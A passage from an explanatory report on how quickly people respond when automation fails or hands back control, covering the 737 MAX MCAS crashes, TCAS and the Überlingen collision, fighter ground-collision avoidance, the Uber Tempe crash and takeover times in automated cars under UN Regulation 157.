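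KNKT also found that the simulations did not include MCAS moving the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees or activating repeatedly. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to trim each one out. In a June 2016 email obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing employee doubted that this was a safety issue, except that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

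### Lion Air 610

On October 28, 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor read about 21 degrees too high. When the aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning, the captain's stick shaker began to vibrate the control column noisily, falsely warning of a stall, and continued for most of the flight. The crew also received alerts that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

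MCAS first activated about two minutes after takeoff, when the flaps were fully up, and ran for ten seconds. The captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, faster than Boeing had assumed. But he was responding to the force on the column, not to MCAS, which pulling back could not stop. He used the trim switch only after MCAS had finished. The certification assumption made little distinction between reacting quickly and diagnosing the problem correctly.

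He then had the flaps extended, which prevented MCAS from activating. The flaps came up again within three minutes, with no discussion on the voice recording, and the activations resumed. For more than five minutes, the captain trimmed the nose back up after each one, about every 15 seconds. The first officer was busy with air traffic control instructions and a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which he had trouble finding. Neither pilot identified the uncommanded trim as a runaway stabilizer, a failure whose procedure pilots memorize. After 21 successive activations, by Barshi and colleagues' count, the captain handed over control without mentioning how much he had been trimming.

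The table shows what happened next, based on the flight data in the KNKT report. A trim reading of zero means the stabilizer is fully nose-down.

| Seconds after the first officer took control | Event | Trim reading | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | MCAS activates for 8 seconds | 5.4 falling to 3.4 | |
| 14 | First officer trims up for 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 21 | MCAS activates for about 3 seconds, then he trims up for 1 second | 2.9 | 65 pounds |
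| 25 | He trims up for 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 33 | MCAS activates for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 42 | He trims up for 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 49 | MCAS activates for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |
| 52 | He trims up for 2 seconds; the descent exceeds 10,000 feet a minute | | |
| 60 | The flight data end | | |

In that minute MCAS ran for about 24 seconds and the first officer trimmed against it for 10. His corrections were also slower, because with the flaps up the pilots' switches run the trim motor at the lower of its two speeds, while MCAS ran it at the higher one. He eventually needed to pull with more than 100 pounds of force, while US rules allow at most 75 for a short pull with both hands.

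The crash came more than nine minutes after the first activation, far longer than Boeing thought the crew needed to respond. But the crew had most of that time only because the captain kept trimming. After he stopped, the first officer had less than a minute to work out what the captain had been doing.

A different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the evening before and landed safely. It took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to work out the problem and cut power to the trim motor. That is 55 times the four-second assumption, even though their captain knew about the new sensor and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned him that the aircraft was diving.

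### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On November 7, 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. If a false angle reading caused the nose to trim down, pilots were to follow the runaway-stabilizer procedure, disconnect the trim motor with two cutout switches, and leave it disconnected. The directive listed possible symptoms but did not mention MCAS. The FAA later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the U.S. Air Force, objected that the list of symptoms was too general to help pilots recognize an MCAS failure. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive.

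On March 10, 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees just after takeoff from Addis Ababa. The captain's stick shaker started, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. According to the NTSB's summary of the preliminary accident report, MCAS then trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain corrected part of the movement. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS activated again. He fully countered the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of balance from the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and set them.

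This stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the pilots' own trim switches. To bring the nose up, they had to move the stabilizer with a hand wheel, and according to the preliminary findings they could not make manual trim work. The wheel is connected to the stabilizer by cables, so the pilots have to supply the force. The control column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the stabilizer. When pilots pull hard against nose-down trim, air pressure on the elevators also loads the stabilizer and makes the wheel stiff. The load grows with roughly the square of airspeed, so flying 40% faster about doubles it, and flight 302 was fast. Easing the pull would have freed the wheel but dropped the nose, and the aircraft had little height to lose.

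The recorder shows two brief nose-up movements from the pilots' electric switches about 32 seconds before impact, so someone had probably turned the motor back on. Five seconds later, after six minutes in the air, MCAS activated again and the aircraft began its final dive.

Unlike the Lion Air crew, these pilots found the right switches. But the switches could only stop the stabilizer from moving further, and by then the crew had no workable way to undo the movement that had already happened. The same procedure had worked on the earlier Lion Air flight, where the crew controlled the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the journey. Whether the procedure worked depended on the aircraft's speed and how far out of balance it was when the pilots used it.

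### The part played by crews and mechanics

Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board* that Boeing's position was that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. KNKT did find serious human errors in the Lion Air case. The first officer had misidentified checklists in training too, and neither pilot declared an emergency, so the controller kept giving them new headings. The repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor. An engineer did not record the values from the installation test, and the photographs he offered as proof of the test came from another aircraft. The captain of the previous flight did not report the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches.

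The certification assumption can't be justified by pointing out that any of several people could probably have prevented the Lion Air crash by doing their job better. US rules require that pilots be able to counter such failures without exceptional skill, and the NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, responded differently from how Boeing had assumed. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training, with the FAA's agreement. A software mistake had disabled an alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors on any MAX without an optional display, which only about a fifth of airlines had bought. The alert could have pointed mechanics to the bad sensor after the Lion Air plane's previous flight.

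It is harder to judge how much difference better training would have made. The NTSB stressed that its study did not analyze the pilots' actions. Training on MCAS would probably have shortened the 3 minutes and 40 seconds, but nothing in the record suggests that it would have brought an average crew down to four seconds amid several alarms. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes a draft FAA review from after the first crash. The draft found that Boeing had met every certification requirement, but implied that the reaction-time assumptions were faulty. FAA managers were still reviewing it when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed.

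### Limiting what MCAS could do

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after the second crash. Boeing rewrote MCAS with three restrictions, which it described to KNKT in 2019:

- MCAS compares both angle sensors and does not activate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high.
- It can never move the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract by pulling back on the column.

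These are *action limits set in advance*, which restrict what a machine may do without human approval. The sensor comparison alone would have kept MCAS from activating on both accident flights, where the sensors differed by about 21 and 59 degrees. With only two sensors, the computer cannot determine which one is wrong, so it has to disable MCAS when they disagree. That is acceptable for MCAS, which pilots seldom need, but not for a system that has to keep running.

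The other two restrictions matter if both sensors are wrong in the same way. Boeing had originally reasoned that pilots could control the aircraft with the column alone, which was true for one activation but not for several in a row. Under the new limits, pulling back on the column, a pilot's first instinct, should always be enough to keep control. This gives the crew minutes to diagnose the fault, without requiring pilots to react any faster.

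According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing's KC-46 military tanker already had a version of MCAS that used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the control column.

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directs the FAA to make manufacturers use realistic pilot response times when they assess significant changes to an existing design. Establishing which response times are realistic is harder. The NTSB had recommended that manufacturers consider every alarm that might accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and then re-examine the assumptions its guidance permits. It also wanted cockpit systems that show pilots which action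 to take first when several alarms sound at once.

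## Aircraft collision avoidance: when the machine should act for the pilot

The failures of MCAS, which had too much authority over the aircraft, are a reason to be wary of software that moves the controls by itself. But in the last seconds before a collision, waiting for the pilot can be just as deadly. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners tells pilots to climb or descend, and the pilots fly the maneuver. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighters takes control and flies the escape.

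### How TCAS warns pilots

TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to track their distance and altitude. It estimates the time until two aircraft are closest by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. According to an FAA guide, pilots hear "traffic, traffic" 20 to 48 seconds before that point, with longer warnings at higher altitudes. They should then look for the other aircraft, but not maneuver. If the danger remains, TCAS gives an instruction such as "climb" or "descend" 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers exchange messages so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". Below about 1,000 feet, TCAS gives no instructions.

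The TCAS logic assumes that pilots will start to maneuver within 5 seconds of a first instruction and within 2.5 seconds of a revised one. Suppose an airliner flying level at 30,000 feet gets a "climb" instruction 35 seconds before it would hit another aircraft. If the pilot starts after 5 seconds and pulls up as firmly as the logic assumes, the airliner takes about 3 more seconds to reach the required climb of 1,500 feet a minute. It gains about 710 feet by the time the two aircraft pass, which is more than the 600 feet TCAS aims for at that altitude. Each second of delay reduces the gain by 25 feet, so the pilot could start a little over nine seconds after the instruction and still gain 600 feet, even if the other aircraft did not maneuver.

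Earlier warnings would give pilots more time, but more of the warnings would be unnecessary. The FAA and the airlines rejected previous collision-avoidance systems because crews would have stopped believing the warnings after constant false alarms around busy airports.

### Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 carrying two pilots and cargo to Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A center in Zurich was controlling both aircraft, and both had working TCAS. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute.

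| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | The pilot starts to descend; TCAS issues "climb" | TCAS issues "descend" |
| 34 | | The pilot switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 33 | The copilot points out the climb instruction; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
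| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people | |

The Tupolev crew reacted quickly, beginning to descend before the controller had finished speaking. But the TCAS instruction arrived at the same moment, and they had no clear rule for choosing between the two. The BFU found that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. After the copilot spoke up, the pilot flying briefly pulled back on the column, which kept the descent from steepening. Then the controller repeated his order, and the pilot pushed forward again. Neither crew had yet told the controller about its TCAS instruction, and he said the Boeing was to the Tupolev's right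 when it was to the left.

Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, had known about the danger for longer. An alarm alerted them 128 seconds before the collision, and they tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but maintenance work had cut the direct lines. The Karlsruhe controllers had no authority to instruct the aircraft without first consulting Zurich. In Zurich, the same work had disabled the visual conflict warning, and one controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested.

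Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, now requires pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller's instruction conflicts with it, as does the FAA's guide. This rule shortens the time the crew needs to respond, because they no longer have to decide which instruction to follow. Engineers also changed the software so that TCAS can reverse its instructions in more cases where one pilot goes the wrong way.

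### How often pilots follow TCAS

Pilots often follow TCAS instructions late or too weakly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from busy European airspace to check what aircraft were doing eight seconds after an instruction, which allowed five seconds for the pilot to react plus the time an aircraft takes to change its vertical speed. Of 894 instructions to climb, descend or level off, pilots were following 55% correctly. In 31% of cases the response was too weak, in 9% there was none, and in 1% the aircraft was going the wrong way. The remaining responses were excessive.

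Compliance was lower for instructions to climb or descend, at about a third. When the aircraft had been flying level, only 2 of 38 cases met the standard, and 24 showed no response. The sample is small, but it covers the situation in which the pilot has to do the most.

*What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an earlier article from the same project, reported worse compliance, with pilots following only 38% of instructions and responding to 34% by flying in the opposite direction. Its method made no allowance for reaction time, so it could count an aircraft as disobeying a "level off" instruction while the pilot was already slowing the climb. The later analysis found that most of the "opposite" responses were just late.

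Lateness still matters. In the closest encounters, the seven aircraft that climbed or descended as instructed passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of about 460 feet, compared with about 280 feet for the 26 that did not respond.

One likely reason for poor compliance is lack of practice. The 2020 article counted one instruction for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every nine years. Pilots also rely on what they can see. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed* describes a survey of 3,800 pilots, who had not followed 15% of instructions, most often because they could see the other aircraft. The FAA's guide allows pilots not to follow an instruction if they can be sure of staying clear, but that is hard to judge at night and at high speed. The Tupolev's commander had said 56 seconds before the collision that the other aircraft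 was in sight.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

A fighter pilot may be unable to follow any instruction, because hard turns drain blood from the brain and can make the pilot pass out. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a US Air Force student who lost consciousness in his F-16 during a turn at more than 8 G, or eight times normal gravity. The aircraft fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor called on the radio for him to recover. With less than four seconds left before impact, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it into a climb.

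The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and velocity and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 G and then hands back control. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed it with Lockheed Martin to start the recovery "at the last instant".

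No single height or number of seconds before impact can define when the machine should act, because a diving aircraft keeps losing height until the pull-up is complete. At a constant speed v, the height lost is (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)], where g is the acceleration due to gravity, γ is the dive angle and n is the strength of the pull in G. A jet diving at 500 knots over flat ground loses about 330 feet in a 5-G pull-up from a 20-degree dive, and about 1,560 feet from a 45-degree dive. If the jet in the steeper dive needs a second to roll upright first, it loses another 600 feet. The recovery then has to begin at about 2,160 feet, or 3.6 seconds before impact, with no allowance for error.

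A system that always acted at 2,160 feet would interrupt many safe shallow dives, but waiting until 330 feet would be far too late for the steep dive. Popular Science describes two rescues of unconscious pilots in which the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

Shapiro lists three requirements for the system, in order of priority:

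1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Preventing collisions is the lowest design priority, so the designers have to accept some crashes that a more aggressive system would prevent. Still, AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of the deaths from such crashes.

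Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The Air Force had expected it to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life. Counting a "save" requires a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. The student's instructor, for example, had to watch the cockpit recording to find out who or what had pulled the aircraft up. But that judgment is fairly safe when the pilot was unconscious and seconds from hitting the ground. The US Navy will install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

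### Why acting late preserves the pilot's authority

Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose and pull up with little time to spare. A system that took control ten seconds before impact would keep interrupting them, and they would want to turn it off. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) waits until the last possible moment, when the only alternative is a crash, so it doesn't prevent anything the pilot could want to do. Until then, the pilot can fly as low and as steeply as the mission requires. Auto GCAS can wait this long because it detects the danger and responds much faster than a person can.

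Automatic ground collision avoidance works partly because the danger is well defined. No pilot wants to hit the ground, whatever the mission. The system's predictions are also reliable, because hills do not move and it projects the flight path only a few seconds ahead. Finally, designers know that pulling up is nearly always safe, because it takes the aircraft away from the ground. If any of these conditions were missing, late action could be dangerous, because a system that misclassified a safe situation as deadly would take control when the pilot had the least time to take it back.

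Late action also leaves no time for a second attempt. If Auto GCAS fails to start, even an alert pilot may be unable to recover, so having the system does not justify taking more risks. Testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. This is strong evidence of reliability, but if the tests were independent, a true failure rate as high as about one in 560 would still be consistent with that record. The tests also do not show how often the system pulls up needlessly on ordinary missions.

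An F-16 pilot can cancel an automatic recovery with a switch on the control stick. That protects the pilot if the terrain map is wrong, but it also lets a disoriented pilot cancel a recovery that is needed. I think the switch is still worth having, since an unconscious pilot cannot press it and an alert one may have information the computer lacks.

### Airliners that fly the maneuver themselves

Some Airbus airliners can now fly TCAS maneuvers through the autopilot, which removes the pilot's reaction time. TCAS meets the conditions for automatic action less well than Auto GCAS does, because it has to predict 15 to 35 seconds ahead, and the other aircraft may turn or climb, or its pilot may ignore the instruction from their own TCAS. According to the FAA's guide, TCAS causes some near-collisions but reduces the total to less than a tenth of what it would be without the system.

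Many TCAS instructions are also unnecessary in hindsight. About two thirds of the instructions in the 2020 European data were to level off. These typically occur when aircraft are climbing or descending quickly toward assigned altitudes 1,000 feet apart, because TCAS projects their current vertical speeds forward and has no data showing that the pilots intend to level off. Leveling off a little early does almost no harm, so an airline can tolerate needless level-offs far more often than a fighter pilot could tolerate sudden 5-G climbs. Automating TCAS is therefore reasonable even though it acts much earlier.

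The evidence on how pilots use automatic TCAS is mixed. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots complied fully in 68% of experimental runs. Automatic maneuvers raised full compliance, but they greatly reduced the share of time spent in compliance when the instruction was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Perhaps such a climb looks like a mistake, so pilots intervene. Training also improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

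An autopilot that follows TCAS might not have prevented the Überlingen collision. The Tupolev's crew, obeying the controller, switched off the autopilot's pitch control in the same second that TCAS issued its "climb" instruction. For automation to have helped, they would also have needed to know that TCAS took priority.

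## Automated cars: how long drivers take to resume control

A driver who takes over from an automated car has much the same task as a pilot whose autopilot disconnects, but has much less training and usually less time. Airlines select pilots, train them for emergencies and put two in each cockpit. A driver is often alone, may never have practiced taking over, and may be only a few seconds from the vehicle ahead.

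### Watching the road or waiting for a request

SAE International, an engineering standards organization, divides driving automation into levels. In a Level 2 car, the automation steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and step in without waiting for a signal. In a Level 3 car, the driver can read or watch a film until the car issues a *takeover request*, a signal to resume driving. In the conditions its makers designed it for, a Level 4 car does not need the driver to respond, because it can reach a *safe state* on its own, for example by stopping on the hard shoulder.

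People respond more slowly when they are supervising automation than when they are driving. A driver in full control takes about one second to react when traffic ahead brakes suddenly, according to research reviewed in Eriksson's *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017). In an experiment by Young and Stanton, the automation failed just as the car ahead braked. Drivers took 2.13 seconds to brake if the automation had controlled only their speed, and 2.48 seconds if it had also steered. At 130 km/h, a common motorway limit in Europe, a car would travel another 40 to 54 meters in the extra 1.1 to 1.5 seconds. In an earlier experiment, more than a third of drivers did not regain control after their automatic cruise control failed.

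### The 2018 death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber hoped eventually to do without a driver, but at this stage it employed a safety driver to watch the road and correct the software's mistakes, the same job a driver has in a Level 2 car. The NTSB reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report.

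| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. The car is traveling at about 44 mph. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software keeps changing its classification, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. |
| 1.2 | The software recognizes that a collision is imminent, and a one-second delay begins. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. The car begins to slow and sounds an alert. |
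| 0.02 | The safety driver takes the steering wheel. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had built in the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the safety driver could take over. But the alert sounded only after the delay, so most of the remaining time had passed before the driver was warned. By a rough calculation, full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision speed to below 20 mph, if the brakes had taken hold at once.

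The safety driver had been looking down at her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. But it also faulted Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. A few months earlier, the company had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber had removed two protections against the lapses of attention that Bainbridge warned about.

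### From the alert to stable driving

A Level 3 system requires less attention from the driver, but the driver may have more to do before resuming control when the car requests it. If she is reading a magazine when the car sounds an alert, she has to look up, work out what is wrong and choose a response. She also has to put down the magazine and get her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals before she can steer or brake. She then has to complete the maneuver and settle the car in its lane.

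Researchers have measured different parts of this sequence, including the time until the driver looks at the road or puts her hands on the wheel. The most common measure is *takeover time*, which runs from the request, or from the event that calls for a response, to the driver's first deliberate control input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that researchers usually count this input as starting when the steering wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its travel. They prefer it to the moment the driver's hands reach the wheel, because two studies found that the time people take to get physically ready hardly varies between situations. Grabbing the wheel may be largely a reflex, so it reveals little about whether the driver has understood the problem.

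Takeover time is only part of the time a driver needs, since it leaves out the maneuver itself. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 98 meters in 2.72 seconds, a typical takeover time in experiments. If the driver then brakes hard, at 8 meters per second squared, the car needs another 4.5 seconds and 82 meters to stop. The total is more than seven seconds and about 180 meters.

Drivers who respond quickly may still respond badly. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Outcomes are harder to compare than response times. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went, and no agreed standard. A driver can score well on one common indicator, how close the car came to a collision,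 by slamming on the brakes.

### How long drivers take

The largest meta-analysis of takeover times, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 129 studies and 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, the mean takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. Drivers who had to brake for a prominent red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while those who saw a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds.

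In studies that compared the two directly, drivers holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over than those with free hands, which is 48 meters at 130 km/h. Drivers who had their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with nothing else to do, although few studies tested this. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner after a sound or vibration than after a visual signal alone. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to. The conditions that slowed the average driver also tended to make takeover times vary more, so the slowest drivers fell further behind the average.

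Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency. They periodically asked 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph to resume control, but only when they felt it was safe. The median time was 4.57 seconds when the drivers had been watching the road and 6.06 seconds when the same drivers had been reading *National Geographic*. Times ranged from 1.97 to 25.75 seconds. The longest was from a driver who was not reading, and the car would have traveled about 800 meters in that time at 70 mph.

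These times are long partly because nothing forced the drivers to hurry. Eriksson argues that most takeovers will also be unhurried, for example when a car is about to leave the motorway, so designers should allow for the whole range of drivers, not only the average one. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, he warns that a seven-second deadline, which some researchers had derived from emergencies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly in ordinary traffic.

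Mok and colleagues tested much shorter times in a simulator experiment with 27 drivers, which Liang and colleagues include in their review. The automation shut off without advance notice 2, 5 or 8 seconds before the car reached a hazard. Few of the drivers with 2 seconds got past the hazard safely, while most of those with 5 or 8 seconds did. The cars were traveling at 72 km/h, which covers 40 meters in 2 seconds. The experiment suggests that the minimum time a typical driver needs is between 2 and 5 seconds, but a car that allowed only that minimum would be far from safe, because some drivers would need longer.

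### Why drivers with more time respond later

Zhang and colleagues found that a longer warning increased takeover time by an average of 1.35 seconds. They explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors, adjusts her seat and looks at the traffic before taking the wheel. A driver with five seconds skips most of that, so her shorter takeover time does not mean that she was better prepared.

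Drivers don't simply waste a longer warning. The table shows three experiments from Liang and colleagues' review, with the time left after the average driver's first input in each.

| Experiment | Warning (seconds) | Mean takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues, 120 km/h | 5 | 2.10 | 2.90 |
| | 7 | 2.89 | 4.11 |
| Shahini and colleagues, 64 km/h | 5 | 2.05 | 2.95 |
| | 8 | 2.45 | 5.55 |
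| | 10 | 2.60 | 7.40 |
| Wu and colleagues, 60 km/h | 3 | 2.07 | 0.93 |
| | 7 | 2.98 | 4.02 |
| | 11 | 3.47 | 7.53 |
| | 15 | 3.08 | 11.92 |

In the last experiment, extending the warning from 3 to 15 seconds delayed the average driver's response by one second. That left drivers 11 more seconds to understand the situation and complete the maneuver.

How much time to leave is less clear. Liang and colleagues averaged the recommendations of ten experiments, which allowed 6.00 seconds beyond a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They suggest from this that the best allowance may be two to three times the takeover time. The figure is weaker than it looks because in eight of the ten experiments, the recommended warning was at least as long as the longest one tested. Comparing warnings of 4 and 7 seconds, for example, can show that the longer one is better, but not that it is long enough.

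A warning can also come too early. If the driver looks up and sees nothing wrong, she may take the warning for a false alarm and ignore it. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang et al., 2026) therefore proposes that the car use cabin cameras and sensors to predict how long each driver will need, then add a buffer. That could work for a roadworks zone the car knows about in advance. The car can't give an earlier warning when a load falls off the truck in front, and the paper leaves such emergencies to automatic maneuvers.

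### What short experiments leave out

Drivers probably respond faster in most of these experiments than they would on an ordinary journey. In 92 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, the same people went through several conditions, and drivers responded about a second faster the second time they took over. Eriksson's drivers received a request to switch between manual and automated driving every 30 to 45 seconds. A commuter might go weeks without a request and may have stopped expecting one.

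Average takeover times also leave out the drivers who matter most. Participants who did not respond before the simulated crash had no takeover time to record, so the mean excludes them. Few participants were drunk or had fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues caution that accidents may come from response times beyond the 99.999th percentile, and that their results cannot show how much warning is safe.

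Simulators could also bias the results the other way, since a driver who cannot get hurt has less reason to hurry. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars. But the drivers were in California test programs, and their job was to watch for failures, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly someone would take over after watching a film with the manufacturer's permission.

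### UN Regulation 157: what happens if the driver does not respond

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads, which ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023, the limit has been 130 km/h.

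When the system reaches its limits, it must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, and switch off any film or game on the car's own displays. The car keeps driving, but if the driver has not responded within 4 seconds, the warning must become more insistent and include a vibration or other signal the driver can feel. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a stop with its hazard lights on. It may not begin this until 10 seconds after the request, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

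At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 meters in 10 seconds. Under the regulation, manufacturers should aim for braking no harder than 4 meters per second squared during the maneuver, so stopping takes at least another 9 seconds and 163 meters. A car that holds its speed until the maneuver begins would travel about 524 meters from the first alert to a standstill. At 60 km/h, it would travel about 201 meters. Raising the speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h more than doubled how far ahead a system has to detect situations it cannot handle.

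For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires the request to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. For an unplanned event, it requires a request only as soon as the system detects the problem, so the driver may have far less than 10 seconds. Suppose a car is traveling at 130 km/h when its sensors first detect a stationary truck 200 meters ahead, five and a half seconds away. A driver who takes 6.06 seconds, the median for drivers who were reading in Eriksson's study, would reach the truck before touching the controls. But the car could stop in 163 meters if it braked at once at 4 meters per second squared. The regulation relies on the car to do this, because it requires the system to keep handling traffic after the request, including by emergency braking.

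This arrangement keeps the car under control while the driver works out what is happening. The 10 seconds do not have to be long enough for everyone. Some of Eriksson's drivers took more than twice as long, but under the regulation their cars would have begun to stop by themselves.

The regulation also includes safeguards against a driver taking over by accident when she is not fully alert. If she takes the wheel in response to a request, the system may hand over control only after confirming that she is attentive, for example by checking that she is looking at the road. She can also override the system by deliberately steering with enough force. After the handover, the car must not switch to a lower level of automated steering or speed control, because the driver might then be unsure what she is responsible for.

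Cameras or other sensors have to check throughout the journey that the driver is available. The system must issue a takeover request if she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt. It must also look for at least two signs that she is awake, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it does not find them within 30 seconds, it has to warn her, and if she does not respond within 15 seconds, it has to issue a takeover request. Including the 10 seconds between that request and the start of the stop, a driver who fell asleep could travel for 55 seconds, or about two kilometers at top speed, before the car began to stop. That is acceptable only if the automation can drive safely on its own for that long.

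Stopping is also a less complete safeguard for a car than for many other machines. The regulation requires the car to stop in the least risky place it can reach, but a car that cannot change lanes automatically will stop in its own lane. On a fast motorway, the drivers behind then have to notice the stationary car in time. The hard shoulder is safer, so the ability to change lanes automatically is an important part of protecting a driver who doesn't respond.

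### Sharing control or handing it over

Takeover requests are part of *traded control*, in which the driver and the automation take turns. In *shared control*, they do the same task at the same time. With haptic shared control, the automation gently turns the steering wheel while the driver holds it, so she can feel which way it is steering and push back. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) is a debate in which one author argues for each approach and the third tries to resolve the disagreement.

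Abbink argues that drivers should share control with the automation as long as they are legally responsible for the car. A driver who shares control already has her hands on the wheel, so she doesn't need time to get back into position. She can also feel the automation beginning to go wrong before it fails completely. Abbink cites a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. The drivers who shared control stayed on the road, while all of those who had handed over control ran off it.

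De Winter replies that automation would rarely fail completely just before a curve while the driver isn't watching. He adds that drivers who stay involved can also make errors. He cites a simulator study of emergency swerves around a pedestrian, in which drivers who shared control sometimes prevented the automation from steering them to safety. From its results he calculates the number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation acted correctly in 99% of them and steered into oncoming traffic in the rest. There would be 10 collisions with automation alone, compared with 55 under shared control with strong steering forces and 228 with weak ones.

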